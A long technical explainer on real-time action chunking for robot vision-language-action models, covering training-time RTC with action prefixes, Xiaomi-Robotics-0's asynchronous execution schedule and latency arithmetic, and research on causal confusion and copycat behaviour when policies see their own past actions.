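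For Xiaomi's robot, the difference would be awkward. An extra 21 milliseconds would turn 80 into 101, which is just over three control steps, so the robot would have to wait for a fourth before it could use the new chunk. (The real cost would depend on Xiaomi's action network, which differs from that of π0.5.)

### How well the original RTC worked

Black and colleagues first tested RTC on 12 tasks in Kinetix that involve movements such as throwing, catching and balancing. The simulated machines are controlled by forces, so they cannot hold their position while a model computes. The researchers also added random noise to the actions, which required constant correction. For each task they trained six expert controllers and recorded a million steps of their behaviour, switching between experts from one episode to the next. The recordings therefore contained several strategies for the same task,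 and a model trained on them could easily switch strategies between chunks.

They compared RTC with three other methods at delays of zero to four steps, using chunks of eight actions and 2,048 trials for each result:

- The naive method did worse than RTC, as expected.
- Averaging overlapping chunks did badly even without any delay.
- Bidirectional decoding, which generates many chunks and picks one that fits the old chunk, came closest, but fell further behind as the delay grew. It generated 64 chunks for every one that the robot used.

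RTC also solved more tasks the more often it computed a new chunk, despite the additional switches.

The real-robot tests ran π0.5 on two arms, which were mounted on a mobile base for two of the six tasks. The robot had to light a candle with a match, plug in both ends of an Ethernet cable, make a bed, fold a shirt, fold a batch of laundry and put dishes in a sink. Black and colleagues ran 480 trials, totaling 28 hours of robot time, and measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken.

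RTC had the highest throughput at every delay, and its throughput did not fall with 200 milliseconds of added delay, which brought the total on the mobile robot to about a third of a second. The throughput of synchronous execution fell steadily as the delay grew. But RTC's lead was statistically significant only with 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay. The evidence that RTC beats synchronous execution is weaker with no added delay, when the total was a little over 100 milliseconds, not far from Xiaomi's 80.

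RTC improved task completion most clearly in the candle task, which was the most delicate and the only one that did not allow a second attempt. The robot also completed more of the bed task, the hardest overall, with RTC. In the other tasks, synchronous execution often reached a similar final score but took longer because the robot made more mistakes and had to correct them. Each combination of task, method and delay had only ten trials, so the results for single tasks are less reliable than the averages.

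### Learning to continue from a prefix

In December 2025, Black, Ren and colleagues introduced training-time RTC in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*. The model learns during training to continue from actions the robot has already committed to, so it no longer needs correction when it runs.

An ordinary chunked model learns the probability of a whole chunk given the observation *o*, which includes the camera images and the instruction. With chunks of *T* actions, this is

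*p*(*a*₁, …, *a*_T | *o*)

Training-time RTC instead learns the probability of the later actions given both the observation and the first *d* actions:

*p*(*a*_{d+1}, …, *a*_T | *o*, *a*₁, …, *a*_d)

The first *d* actions are the action prefix. During training, they come from the same recording as the rest of the chunk, so the network learns to predict a demonstrator's next actions from the ones just before. When the robot is running, the prefix comes from the model's own previous chunk, which may be less sensible than anything a demonstrator did.

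The method changes ordinary flow matching in three ways. The prefix contains the true actions without noise. Each action has its own flow time *τ*, which is 1 for the prefix and the usual random value for the rest. The loss covers only the actions after the prefix, since the network would learn nothing from predicting actions it has already received.

The table shows one training example with four actions, a prefix of two and a flow time of 0.25.

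| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded action | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Random noise | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.4 | 0.3 |
| Flow time *τ* | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Number the network receives | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.425 |
| Correct velocity | not used | not used | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The usual mixing formula, *τ* · *a* + (1 − *τ*) · *ε*, gives the recorded action when the flow time *τ* is 1, so the programmer only has to set the flow times in the prefix to 1 to keep it clean. The network also receives the flow times, which mark where the prefix ends.

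A diffusion transformer needs very little change for training-time RTC. It normally uses the flow time to calculate a few numbers that scale and shift all tokens in a layer. With RTC, it calculates these numbers separately for each token, using the same parameters.

On the robot, the software starts from random noise as usual. Before each of the five steps, it overwrites the first *d* actions with the committed ones and sets their flow time to 1. The network then computes a velocity for the remaining actions, with no backward pass. Liu and colleagues measured a running time only 7% longer than the naive method's.

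The delay on a real robot varies, so the length of the prefix has to vary in training too. Black and colleagues picked it at random for each training example. For their robots, each length from 0 to 10 steps was equally likely, which covers delays of up to 200 milliseconds. In simulation, they used short prefixes more often because they had found that the model needed less training on long ones.

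A developer who knows the delay in advance can also train for that delay alone. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) does this when it improves a VLA through trial and error. At the start of an episode, however, it sets the delay to zero because there are no committed actions from an earlier chunk to continue from.

### Equal results with less computing

Training-time RTC was tested on the same Kinetix tasks as the original RTC, again with 2,048 trials per result. To keep the comparison fair, every model was trained for 32 rounds. The model for the original RTC had 32 ordinary rounds, while the model for training-time RTC had 24 ordinary rounds and 8 with prefixes.

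At delays of two steps or more, training-time RTC solved more tasks, and its lead grew with the delay. Black and colleagues suggest that the original method must "work harder" to produce a consistent continuation when the prefix is long. Its correction assumes that a small change to the noisy chunk has a proportional effect on the result, which becomes less accurate as the necessary change grows.

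At delays of zero and one, the new version did very slightly worse. The first actions of a chunk are often part of the prefix, which the loss excludes, so the model gets less training in generating them.

The real-robot tests used π0.6, a newer VLA from Physical Intelligence. The two long tasks were folding a cardboard box and making espresso, which included grinding and tamping the coffee and pouring the drink. π0.6 had not learned to use prefixes in its original training, so the researchers taught it to do so while adapting it to each task, with 8,000 training steps.

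| | Original RTC | Training-time RTC |
|---|---|---|
| Average total delay | 135 ms | 108 ms |
| Delay in control steps of 20 ms | about 7 | about 5 |
| Extra training with prefixes | none | yes |
| Success and speed | similar | similar |

Both versions finished the tasks faster than synchronous execution did. The model ran on a remote server with an H100, a much more powerful chip than the RTX 4090.

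According to the paper's introduction, its method outperforms the original RTC on these two tasks, but in the results the two methods perform about equally. The success rates are plotted with 68% error bars, which are narrower than the usual 95%, so a modest difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

The new version was clearly better in simulation but no better on the robots, possibly because the prefix made up a smaller share of the chunk on the robots. In Kinetix, the advantage appeared when the prefix took up at least two of eight actions, or a quarter of the chunk. On the robots, it took up five to seven of 50 actions, or at most 14%. Xiaomi's delay of three steps is 10% of its 30-action chunk. If this explains the difference, Xiaomi would gain mainly from the shorter computing time and not from better continuations.

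Physical Intelligence adopted the new version itself, using it in a public demonstration in which a robot made espresso.

### What the simpler method gives up

Black and colleagues name two drawbacks. Training-time RTC has no soft weights. It fixes the committed actions completely and ignores everything after them in the old chunk, including actions that could show which strategy the robot was following. With a short prefix, the new chunk can therefore join smoothly and still change to another plan a moment later. (Liu and colleagues have since developed a version that brings soft weights into the training.)

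The other drawback is that developers must decide during training which delays the model should handle. The original RTC can adapt to a slower computer or a worse network connection as long as enough old actions are left. If a model was trained with prefixes of up to ten steps, its developers would probably have to retrain it to handle a prefix of fifteen.

### What Xiaomi took over

*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* uses training-time RTC instead of the original method, so its robot needs no backward passes. Xiaomi adds the prefix only when it adapts the finished model to a particular robot, as Physical Intelligence does with π0.6. The earlier training stages use ordinary chunks.

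During training, Xiaomi picks a prefix length, Δt_c, from 0 to 6 steps. Six steps of 33.3 milliseconds last 200 milliseconds, the same upper limit that Physical Intelligence chose. The model needs 80 milliseconds, so this limit leaves some room for slower computations and delays outside the model.

The prefix goes into the diffusion transformer between the robot's state token and the noisy actions. The prefix actions take the first places in the chunk, so the input does not get longer. With a prefix of three actions, the transformer receives the sink token, the state token, 3 clean actions and 27 noisy ones. It turns the 27 noisy actions into new motion. The vision-language model processes the images and the instruction as before.

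## The timetable that keeps the robot moving

A prefix lets the model continue a motion already under way, but the software still needs rules for when to start each computation, which actions to pass to the model, and where in the new chunk the robot should begin. Xiaomi sets these with a schedule measured in control steps.

### The schedule

The technical report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, numbers the actions of a chunk from 0. The robot and the computer then repeat this cycle:

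1. The robot performs the current chunk up to step T_e, the execution horizon.
2. The software takes the latest images and joint readings and starts computing the next chunk. Its prefix consists of actions T_e to T_e + Δt_c − 1 of the current chunk.
3. The robot carries on with the current chunk in the meantime.
4. When the new chunk is ready, the robot enters it at action Δt_inf, where Δt_inf is the delay in control steps.

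The robot skips the beginning of the new chunk because the time for those actions has passed. The new chunk's actions are numbered from the moment the picture was taken, so its action *k* is meant for the same moment as action T_e + *k* of the old chunk. If the robot started at action 0, it would repeat the motion it had just made. The gripper, which had risen from 10.2 to 10.6 centimetres during the computation, would drop back to 10.2 and rise again.

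The robot has to wait for the first chunk, which the model can compute without a prefix because its training includes prefixes of length zero.

Xiaomi adapted the successor model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, to new tasks with the same asynchronous training, but its arm actions are target poses relative to the arm's pose at the start of the chunk. If the old chunk started at a height of 7 centimetres and the new one starts at 10, a target height of 10.6 centimetres is 3.6 above the start in the old chunk and 0.6 above it in the new one. The software therefore has to recalculate the committed actions relative to the new start before using them as a prefix.

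### One cycle in milliseconds

Xiaomi's chunk has 30 actions, and its 80-millisecond delay counts as three control steps. The report gives no value for T_e. This example assumes a prefix of three actions and a T_e of 15, half the chunk, which Black and colleagues describe as a common choice.

| Time (ms) | Old chunk | New chunk | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 0 | | The robot starts the old chunk |
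| 500 | action 15 | action 0, a copy | The software takes a picture and starts computing |
| 533 | action 16 | action 1, a copy | The computation continues |
| 567 | action 17 | action 2, a copy | The new chunk is ready at 580 |
| 600 | action 18, unused | action 3 | The robot enters the new chunk |
| 1,000 | | action 15 | The software takes the next picture |

(The earlier example with the bar counts control steps from 1, so action 15 here is the movement at step 16 there.)

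From then on, the cycle repeats every 500 milliseconds. The robot performs actions 3 to 17 of each chunk. The chunk's first three actions, numbered 0 to 2, are copies of actions the robot has already performed, and it uses the last 12 only if a computation runs late. The graphics card works for 80 of every 500 milliseconds and is idle for the rest.

### Which schedules work

Xiaomi requires Δt_c to be at least Δt_inf, so that the prefix covers the whole computation. If the prefix contained only actions 15 and 16, the model could generate a different action 17, and its action 18 would continue from that one. But the robot would have performed the old action 17, so switching to the new action 18 could cause a jump.

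According to the project page, also called *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, a prefix longer than the delay guarantees that the robot always has an action to perform. That is true only if the current chunk contains the whole prefix, which requires

T_e + Δt_c ≤ T

With T_e = 28, for example, the old chunk would have just two actions left, which would last 67 milliseconds. The computation takes 80 milliseconds, so the robot would run out of actions and have to stop.

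T_e also has a lower limit. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025), which proposes another way of handling the delay, assumes that the computer can run only one computation at a time, so the interval between computations can't be shorter than the computation itself. For Xiaomi's robot with a three-step prefix, T_e can be anything from 3 to 27. Together, the two limits restrict the delay to at most half the chunk, which is 15 steps or 500 milliseconds.

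Within these limits, a shorter T_e lets the robot react sooner but makes it switch more often. *React When You Need To* (2026) proposes varying the interval, keeping it long while the scene stays much the same and shortening it when something changes. Xiaomi's rule keeps T_e fixed. A good prefix should make a short interval less risky because it makes each switch smoother.

### Putting the sensors on one clock

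The schedule depends on the software knowing when each picture was taken. Cameras and joint sensors deliver their measurements at different moments, so Xiaomi aligns them to a common timeline with 30 ticks per second. At each tick, the software takes the measurement from each sensor that was recorded closest to that time and combines them into one input for the model. Xiaomi does this to keep the inputs consistent with the training data.

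If a camera takes 30 pictures a second, the nearest picture in a recording is at most 16.7 milliseconds from the tick, which is half the time between pictures. A gripper moving at 6 centimetres a second covers 1 millimetre in that time. On a running robot the gap can be larger, because the software can't use a picture that hasn't arrived yet.

The step numbers also depend on the common timeline. Entering the new chunk at action 3 is correct only if the picture shows the scene as it was when action 15 began. If the picture is one step older than the software assumes, it shows the gripper 2 millimetres behind the position that the joint sensors measure, and the model plans from inconsistent inputs.

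In *World Action Models in Real Time*, Cai, Liu and Rong (2026) found that errors of this kind made a robot jitter persistently, and that no method of blending old and new chunks could compensate. Their system, a world action model that generates video and actions together, was much slower, with a delay of about eight 100-millisecond steps. They describe accurate timing as a prerequisite for every method they compared, including training-time RTC.

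### At most 16% faster

With synchronous execution and the same T_e, the robot would move for 500 milliseconds and then stand still for 80. Each cycle would take 580 milliseconds instead of 500, so removing the pauses speeds up the motion by at most

580 / 500 − 1 = 16%

If the synchronous robot also had to wait for the next tick of its 30 Hz clock, each pause would last 100 milliseconds and the ceiling would be 20%.

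A measurement from Physical Intelligence fits this calculation. In a ten-second excerpt from the match-lighting task, Black and colleagues found that RTC performed the same motion 20% faster than synchronous execution. Under synchronous execution, their robot moved for 500 milliseconds at a time and then waited 86 to 96 milliseconds. Removing those pauses would make it at most 17% to 19% faster, or 20% if each pause lasts a whole number of control steps.

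The maximum speedup from asynchronous execution depends on T_e. A synchronous robot that performed all 30 actions before stopping would wait 80 milliseconds for each second of motion, so asynchronous execution could make it at most 8% faster. A robot that stopped after five actions would spend almost a third of its time waiting, so it could become up to 48% faster.

The 16% limit applies only to the motion itself. The actual gain in tasks finished per hour could be higher or lower if the number of mistakes the robot makes also changes, so a difference in completed tasks doesn't directly measure the benefit of removing the pauses.

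### How long a surprise goes unanswered

*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the worst-case reaction time as the longest delay between a change in the scene and the first action based on a picture that shows the change. The delay is longest when the change happens just after the software has taken a picture.

If the scene changes just after a synchronous robot takes a picture, the robot has to finish the current computation, perform the resulting actions, and compute again before it can respond. If the actions last *D* and each computation takes *L*, the response takes *D* + 2*L*. An asynchronous robot that starts each computation as soon as the last one ends needs only 2*L*, because its next picture, taken at most *L* after the change, already shows it.

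Under Xiaomi's rule, the next picture comes T_e steps after the last one. The first Δt_c actions of the chunk computed from it are fixed copies, so the worst-case reaction time is

T_e + Δt_c

In the example this is 18 steps, or 600 milliseconds. The synchronous formula gives 500 + 2 · 80 = 660, so the asynchronous robot is only 60 milliseconds quicker in the worst case. (This comparison slightly favours the synchronous robot, which starts moving the moment its chunk is ready. If it had to wait for the next tick, its worst case would be 700.)

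The robot responds much faster to a change that happens just before it takes a picture. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FASTER* that a change can happen at any point in the cycle, so every reaction time between the shortest and the longest is equally likely. By their formulas, switching from synchronous to asynchronous execution at the same T_e shortens the average reaction time by only half the computing time, or 40 milliseconds for Xiaomi. In the example, the gain is 20 milliseconds because the asynchronous robot waits for the next tick.

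| Schedule | Shortest reaction (ms) | Average (ms) | Longest (ms) | Time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, T_e = 15 | 80 | 370 | 660 | 14% |
| Xiaomi's rule, T_e = 15 | 100 | 350 | 600 | 0% |
| Synchronous, T_e = 3 | 80 | 170 | 260 | 44% |
| Xiaomi's rule, T_e = 3 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 0% |

Changing T_e makes far more difference than changing the mode of execution. But with a T_e this short, a synchronous robot would stand still almost half the time. An asynchronous robot wouldn't pause at all, so it can use a much shorter T_e than a synchronous one. Xiaomi hasn't reported the number that determines how much its robot benefits.

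The same distinction matters for the large speed-ups in the literature. Tang and colleagues calculate a worst case of 564.6 milliseconds for synchronous π0.5 on an RTX 4090 and 64.6 milliseconds for their asynchronous version, 8.7 times faster. Their synchronous robot performs 25 actions between pictures, while the asynchronous one computes continuously. If both performed 25 actions between pictures, the asynchronous figure would be about 532 milliseconds, an improvement of only 6%, so nearly all of the gain comes from taking pictures more often.

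A smoother transition doesn't make the robot react sooner either. When Lu and colleagues had a robot play table tennis, it reacted about as fast with training-time RTC as with the naive method, since both use the same schedule. It scored moderately higher with training-time RTC because its swing was smoother.

### Planning from a picture taken in motion

An asynchronous robot can be less precise than a synchronous one even when it reacts faster on average. It takes each picture while still carrying out the old plan and keeps following that plan until the new chunk takes over.

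Suppose the gripper is moving towards a Lego brick at 2 millimetres per step, and the picture shows it heading slightly too far left. A synchronous robot stops, computes, and corrects its course from roughly the position in the picture. An asynchronous robot keeps moving while it computes, so it travels another 6 millimetres in the wrong direction before it corrects its course. If the brick is 4 millimetres away, the gripper touches it before the correction begins.

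The model can infer from the prefix where the arm should be by then, but not whether the arm followed its commands exactly or whether the brick moved when the gripper touched it.

The picture also gets older as the robot works through a chunk. *Leave No Observation Behind* gives its age for each action as at least the delay and, in the worst case, the delay plus the execution horizon. In the example, the picture is 100 milliseconds old when the robot starts the new chunk and 600 milliseconds old when it leaves it. For a synchronous robot with the same T_e, the range is 80 to 580 milliseconds. Asynchronous execution therefore adds little to the age of the picture. The main difference is that the arm moves during the first 100 milliseconds after the picture is taken instead of holding still.

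(The synchronous robot may not be completely still when it takes its picture. Xiaomi starts the computation immediately after the last action, and an arm that trails its commands, like the one Yang and colleagues measured, would still be moving. But it is at least approaching a fixed target.)

Xiaomi gives a similar explanation for its own Lego tests, where the synchronous versions succeeded slightly more often. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, asynchronous methods are less reactive and therefore grasp less precisely. An imprecise grasp creates tension between the bricks and the gripper's fingers, which can send bricks flying out of the workspace.

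The loss can be small. When Cai, Liu and Rong had a robot insert a block into a slot, synchronous execution scored 72.5 out of 100 and asynchronous execution with training-time RTC scored 70. Each method had only five trials, so the difference in scores could easily be chance. The asynchronous robot finished in 12.1 seconds instead of 19.4.

A sudden change, such as an obstacle appearing in the gripper's path, is harder to handle. The new chunk should depart from the old motion as soon as possible, but the prefix makes it begin with that motion. Cai, Liu and Rong consider the prefix harmful here, and none of the methods they tested solves the problem. Part of the harm is unavoidable, because the robot will have performed the committed actions before any new plan is ready. A prefix longer than the delay adds to the harm by fixing actions that the model could still have changed.

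### When a computation runs late

A prefix of three actions covers 100 milliseconds. Xiaomi's model computes for 80, which leaves 20 for variations in computing time and delays outside the model. Lu and colleagues also measured 80.0 milliseconds for π0.5 on an RTX 4090, with a variation of only 1.6, so computing time may be quite predictable on a computer that does nothing else. But delays outside the model added 42 milliseconds on Physical Intelligence's mobile robot. The same delay would bring Xiaomi's total to 122 milliseconds, which would take four actions to cover.

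If the new chunk arrives after four steps, the robot has already performed the old action 18, which was not in the prefix. The new chunk may contain a different action for that step. For example, the old chunk might keep raising the gripper by 0.2 centimetres per step, while the new chunk levels off at 10.7 centimetres right after the prefix because the new picture shows that the gripper is high enough.

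| Delay (steps) | Last height from old chunk (cm) | First height from new chunk (cm) | Change (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, as planned | 10.6 | 10.7 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 10.7 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 10.7 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 11.2 | 10.7 | −0.5 |

One extra step makes little difference here, but the jump grows with every further step. It would also be larger if the new chunk took a different route.

Cai, Liu and Rong found the same pattern in recorded demonstrations. They computed pairs of chunks from pictures taken four steps apart and compared the actions planned for the same moments. With training-time RTC, the two chunks agreed almost perfectly within the expected delay of eight steps, then increasingly diverged. The researchers had set the expected delay to the median delay they measured, a less cautious forecast than the original RTC's, so up to half of the chunks could have arrived too late.

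The table assumes that the software counts the steps that have actually passed. If it always entered the new chunk at action 3, a late chunk would cause a jump even if both plans agreed perfectly. After a five-step delay, for example, the gripper would be at 11.0 centimetres and action 3 would send it back to 10.8. Xiaomi's report doesn't state whether the software measures Δt_inf each time or uses a fixed value.

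A chunk that arrives early does little harm, so Xiaomi can add a safety margin by making the prefix longer. A prefix of four actions covers 133 milliseconds, and one of six covers 200. But each extra action delays every reaction by another 33 milliseconds, even when the computation is on time. With T_e = 15 and a prefix of six, the worst-case reaction time would be 700 milliseconds, compared with 660 for the synchronous robot.

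### What a slower card can do

The longest prefix in Xiaomi's training is six steps, or 200 milliseconds. If there were no other delays, a graphics card up to 2.5 times slower than the RTX 4090 could finish a computation in that time. The Jetson Thor would probably be fast enough. A computation on it would take 108 to 123 milliseconds, which rounds up to four steps, assuming the estimated minimum of 90 milliseconds and software as efficient as the tuned π0 program.

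A cheaper desktop card might be too slow. Lu and colleagues measured π0.5 at 303 milliseconds on an RTX 4060, 3.8 times as long as on the RTX 4090. If Xiaomi's model slowed down by the same factor, its delay would be ten steps, well outside the trained range. (The standard RTX 4060 also has only 8 gigabytes of memory, too little for Xiaomi's parameters at 16 bits each.)

A delay outside the range may not require retraining. Agouzoul found that training-time RTC also worked with delays longer than those used in training, both for small networks in Kinetix and for SmolVLA on simulated household tasks. This may not hold for Xiaomi's model, because Xiaomi changed the training in several ways and hasn't reported tests with longer prefixes.

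The schedule would still work with a ten-step delay, as long as T_e was between 10 and 20. But even with computations running back to back, the robot could take 20 steps, or 667 milliseconds, to react to a surprise. With the shortest possible schedule on an RTX 4090, it would take at most 200 milliseconds.

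## Why a model that sees its recent actions may repeat them

The schedule determines how soon a new image can change the robot's motion, but a sooneresponse helps little if the model barely uses the image, which an action prefix makes more likely. People move smoothly, so each recorded action resembles the ones before it, and a model that receives the last few actions can often predict the next ones without the images.

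Suppose that in 95 of 100 training examples the gripper keeps rising by 0.2 centimetres per step, and in the other five the demonstrator changes course because of something visible in the images. Without a prefix, the model needs the images to work out where the gripper should go in all 100. If it is given a prefix of 10.2, 10.4 and 10.6 centimetres, it can get the 95 right by continuing to 10.8. Those examples then produce almost no error, and because training only corrects errors, only the other five still teach the model to use the images. Situations like those five are the ones in which the robot has to react.

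*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* describes this shortcut as a side effect of training-time RTC and says it caused a robot to keep flinging the same towel. Researchers had been finding versions of the shortcut in imitation learning for years.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A second network, trained with the dashboard covered, has to learn to brake when it sees a pedestrian, and it drives well.

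They call this causal misidentification, or causal confusion, because the network treats an effect of the driver's action as its cause. The mistake is harmless while an expert chooses the actions, since the light and the braking then always occur together, but it causes harm once the network's own actions determine its next inputs.

To test this, they trained otherwise identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action as an input. The tasks were driving a car up a hill, controlling a one-legged hopping robot, and playing three Atari games, in which the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not trained on. But the networks that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as the others, or never did.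 In Pong, the network with the previous action predicted the expert's actions better but scored lower in the game.

An earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues cite as evidence, showed the same pattern. A network that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't. But when driving in simulation, it covered about half the distance the other network did, needed more than twice as many interventions, and had nearly twice as many collisions.

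So a developer can't find this problem by comparing the model's predictions with recordings, which is the easiest test to run. A model that copies its recent actions may even do better on this test than one that doesn't.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy in the 2019 paper was to test which inputs matter. They trained one network that could work with any of its inputs switched off, ran it with different combinations of inputs, and kept the one that earned the most reward. On the hill and hopping tasks, this took only tens of trials. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues proposed choosing which inputs to hide by varying the state in which each run starts, without asking an expert or measuring rewards. They tested this on two simple simulated systems.

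### Copycats

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the case in which the misleading input is the previous action. Its example is a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. In a recording of this, a network that always repeats the last action predicts every step correctly except the one where the car starts moving, but a real car controlled by that network would never drive off.

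They expected copying when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the network can easily recover past actions from its inputs. Training-time RTC meets both conditions, since Xiaomi's actions are a thirtieth of a second apart and the model receives the past ones directly.

The experiments used six simulated robots. Each network received the joint positions from the current and previous steps, but no velocities. To measure copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, once on the expert's motion and once on the imitator's. The imitator's actions were easier to predict on all six robots. The prediction error for the imitator was about a third of that for the expert on HalfCheetah, and about a fortieth on the humanoid. Robots whose actions were more predictable, relative to the expert's, tended to earn less reward. One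 walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah robots never started moving.

Removing the history would have made most of the robots perform worse. On five of the six, the network given two steps of positions did better than one given a single step, despite the copying, because two positions show how fast a joint is moving.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried to remove only the misleading part. A second network tried to reconstruct the previous action from the first network's internal representation, and the first network learned to prevent this. The second network also received the correct next action, so the first had no reason to discard anything about the past that helped to predict it. The researchers also limited how much information the representation could carry. The walking robot's average reward rose from 592 to 1,296 and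 the hopping robot's from 293 to 1,086, while the experts earned 2,428 and 1,780. With camera images as input, though, the improvement was not significant, which is a serious limitation for using the method in a VLA.

### Whether newer models still copy

The evidence from modern robot models is mixed. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the predictability test on three simulated manipulation tasks. Older models, which output a single best guess, copied their past actions too much. Diffusion policies, which generate actions from noise much as flow matching does, had the opposite fault. By this measure, their successive actions depended on each other 10 to 100 times less than the demonstrators' did. To correct this, Torne and colleagues trained the model to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, which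 tripled the success rate of models that see a long history.

This doesn't rule out copying in Xiaomi's model, because the diffusion policies received past observations and had to infer the actions from them, whereas a prefix contains the actions themselves.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained close to 200 policies and found that long histories often did little harm, given enough data and a suitable network. A diffusion transformer was the least suitable of the three networks they compared. They also point out that nobody has rigorously established how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies. Other recent work, including *Workspace Models* (2026) and *BPP* (2026), still treats copying as a real risk. *BPP* adds that a model with a long history can also learn irrelevant patterns that don't involve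 past actions.

*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers found the problem in their own models, which they trained with training-time RTC. Their set-up resembles Xiaomi's, with chunks of 30 actions, 30 control steps a second, and prefixes of 0 to 7 actions in training. In one case, after the robot failed to pick up a bottle, they generated the next chunk from the same image with and without the prefix. With the prefix, the arm continued towards the bin even though it wasn't holding the bottle. The motion generated without the prefix was less smooth, but it responded to the missed grasp.

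They also had the robot fold T-shirts with two prefix lengths, using the same trained model.

| Prefix | Shirts folded | Average score (out of 5) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 actions | 5 of 10 | 3.9 | 309 s |
| 1 action | 8 of 10 | 4.6 | 237 s |

The short prefix did better on all three measures, but ten trials each is very few. If the length made no difference, chance would still produce a gap of at least three shirts about a third of the time. The bottle is only one example, but it shows the mechanism more clearly than the success rates do.

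Allshire and colleagues recommend a shorter prefix as the simplest remedy, though it makes the motion somewhat less smooth. Xiaomi can't shorten its prefix much, because the prefix has to cover three control steps.

The prefix is also useful when a human operator takes over and then returns control. The software gives the model the operator's last few actions as a prefix, which helps when the image alone doesn't determine what to do next, such as whether to retry a fold or move on. It helps because the prefix contains information about what the demonstrator was doing, and the second explanation of the problem starts from this fact.

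### A perfectly trained model would differ too

Even if both had learned perfectly, a model trained with a prefix would generally not behave like the original model, which starts from the current observation (Zoellner, O'Mahoney and colleagues, *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment*, September 2026).

They compare two predictions of the same stretch of motion, *U*, which begins when the robot switches to the new chunk. The original policy predicts it from the observation at the switch, *o*⁺. The prefix model has to start earlier, so it predicts *U* from an older observation, *o*⁻, and the prefix, *P*. With perfect training, the two models learn these probabilities from the recordings:

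original policy: *p*(*U* | *o*⁺)

prefix model: *p*(*U* | *o*⁻, *P*)

To isolate the effect of the prefix, Zoellner and colleagues first assume that the observations show the full physical state and that the same actions from the same state always have the same result. Then *o*⁻ and *P* together determine *o*⁺. The prefix model could work out the state at the switch exactly, so its old picture would not put it at a disadvantage, and one would expect the two predictions to be the same.

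Their Proposition 1 gives the average difference between them:

E[ D( *p*(*U* | *o*⁻, *P*) ‖ *p*(*U* | *o*⁺) ) ] = I( *U* ; *o*⁻, *P* | *o*⁺ )

E is the average over the recordings. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero only if they are identical. On the right, I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the older observation and the prefix give about the next motion once the state at the switch is known.

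The two models agree only if the demonstrators' next motion depends on the current state alone, a condition statisticians call the Markov property. The proof uses the definition of the right-hand side, which is the average divergence between a prediction from *o*⁻, *P* and *o*⁺ together and a prediction from *o*⁺ alone. Since *o*⁻ and *P* already determine *o*⁺, omitting *o*⁺ from the first prediction's inputs doesn't change that prediction.

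People's actions don't depend only on what they currently see, so they lack the Markov property. When Lazzati and colleagues analyzed the recordings for their 90 simulated household tasks, a model predicted the demonstrator's action better from a picture up to 17 steps old than from the current one, and best from a picture 10 steps old. An older picture could not have been more informative if the demonstrators had responded only to what they currently saw. Pauses are one cause, as in one task where the demonstrator stopped for several steps at a drawer handle.

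### A stuck lid

Suppose people demonstrate how to open a jar with a stuck lid. At each step they either twist the lid or tap it, and they repeat their previous action 90% of the time. The jar looks the same after a twist as after a tap, and the two actions are equally common.

| What the model knows | Next motion is a twist | Next motion is a tap |
|---|---|---|
| The last motion was a twist | 90% | 10% |
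| The last motion was a tap | 10% | 90% |
| Only the current state | 50% | 50% |

The original policy receives only the current state, so it learns the last row. Its uncertainty about the next motion is that of a coin toss, or 1 bit. The prefix reveals the last motion, which reduces the uncertainty to

−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The prefix therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the next motion. By Proposition 1, that is also the average divergence between the two models.

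The difference matters most when an action isn't working. If the lid stays stuck after a twist, the prefix model has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of twisting five more times in a row, compared with 3% (0.5⁵) for the original policy. The prefix model has learned exactly what the demonstrators did, but they may have continued for a reason the cameras didn't record, such as feeling the lid start to give.

On a real robot, the observation at the switch is also uncertain: the towel may slip, or a camera may miss something. The equation then no longer holds exactly, because averaging over the possible observations can hide part of the difference. The mutual information becomes an upper limit on the gap between the averaged predictions. But the uncertainty also creates a second problem for the prefix model, which has to choose a plan before the observation is available.

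### Learning from the original policy

Zoellner and colleagues address the two problems separately. First, they train the prefix model to predict what the original policy would do at the switch, instead of what the demonstrator did next. The model still receives the older observation and the prefix. In the jar example, it would learn to twist half the time, regardless of the last motion.

The original policy generates actions by flow matching, so it can supply velocities as training targets as well as finished action chunks. The software mixes one of these chunks with noise, then uses the original policy to compute the velocity, given the observation at the switch. The prefix model learns to output the same velocity for the actions after its prefix. If several observations are possible at the switch, a perfectly trained model learns the average of the original policy's action probabilities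 over all of them.

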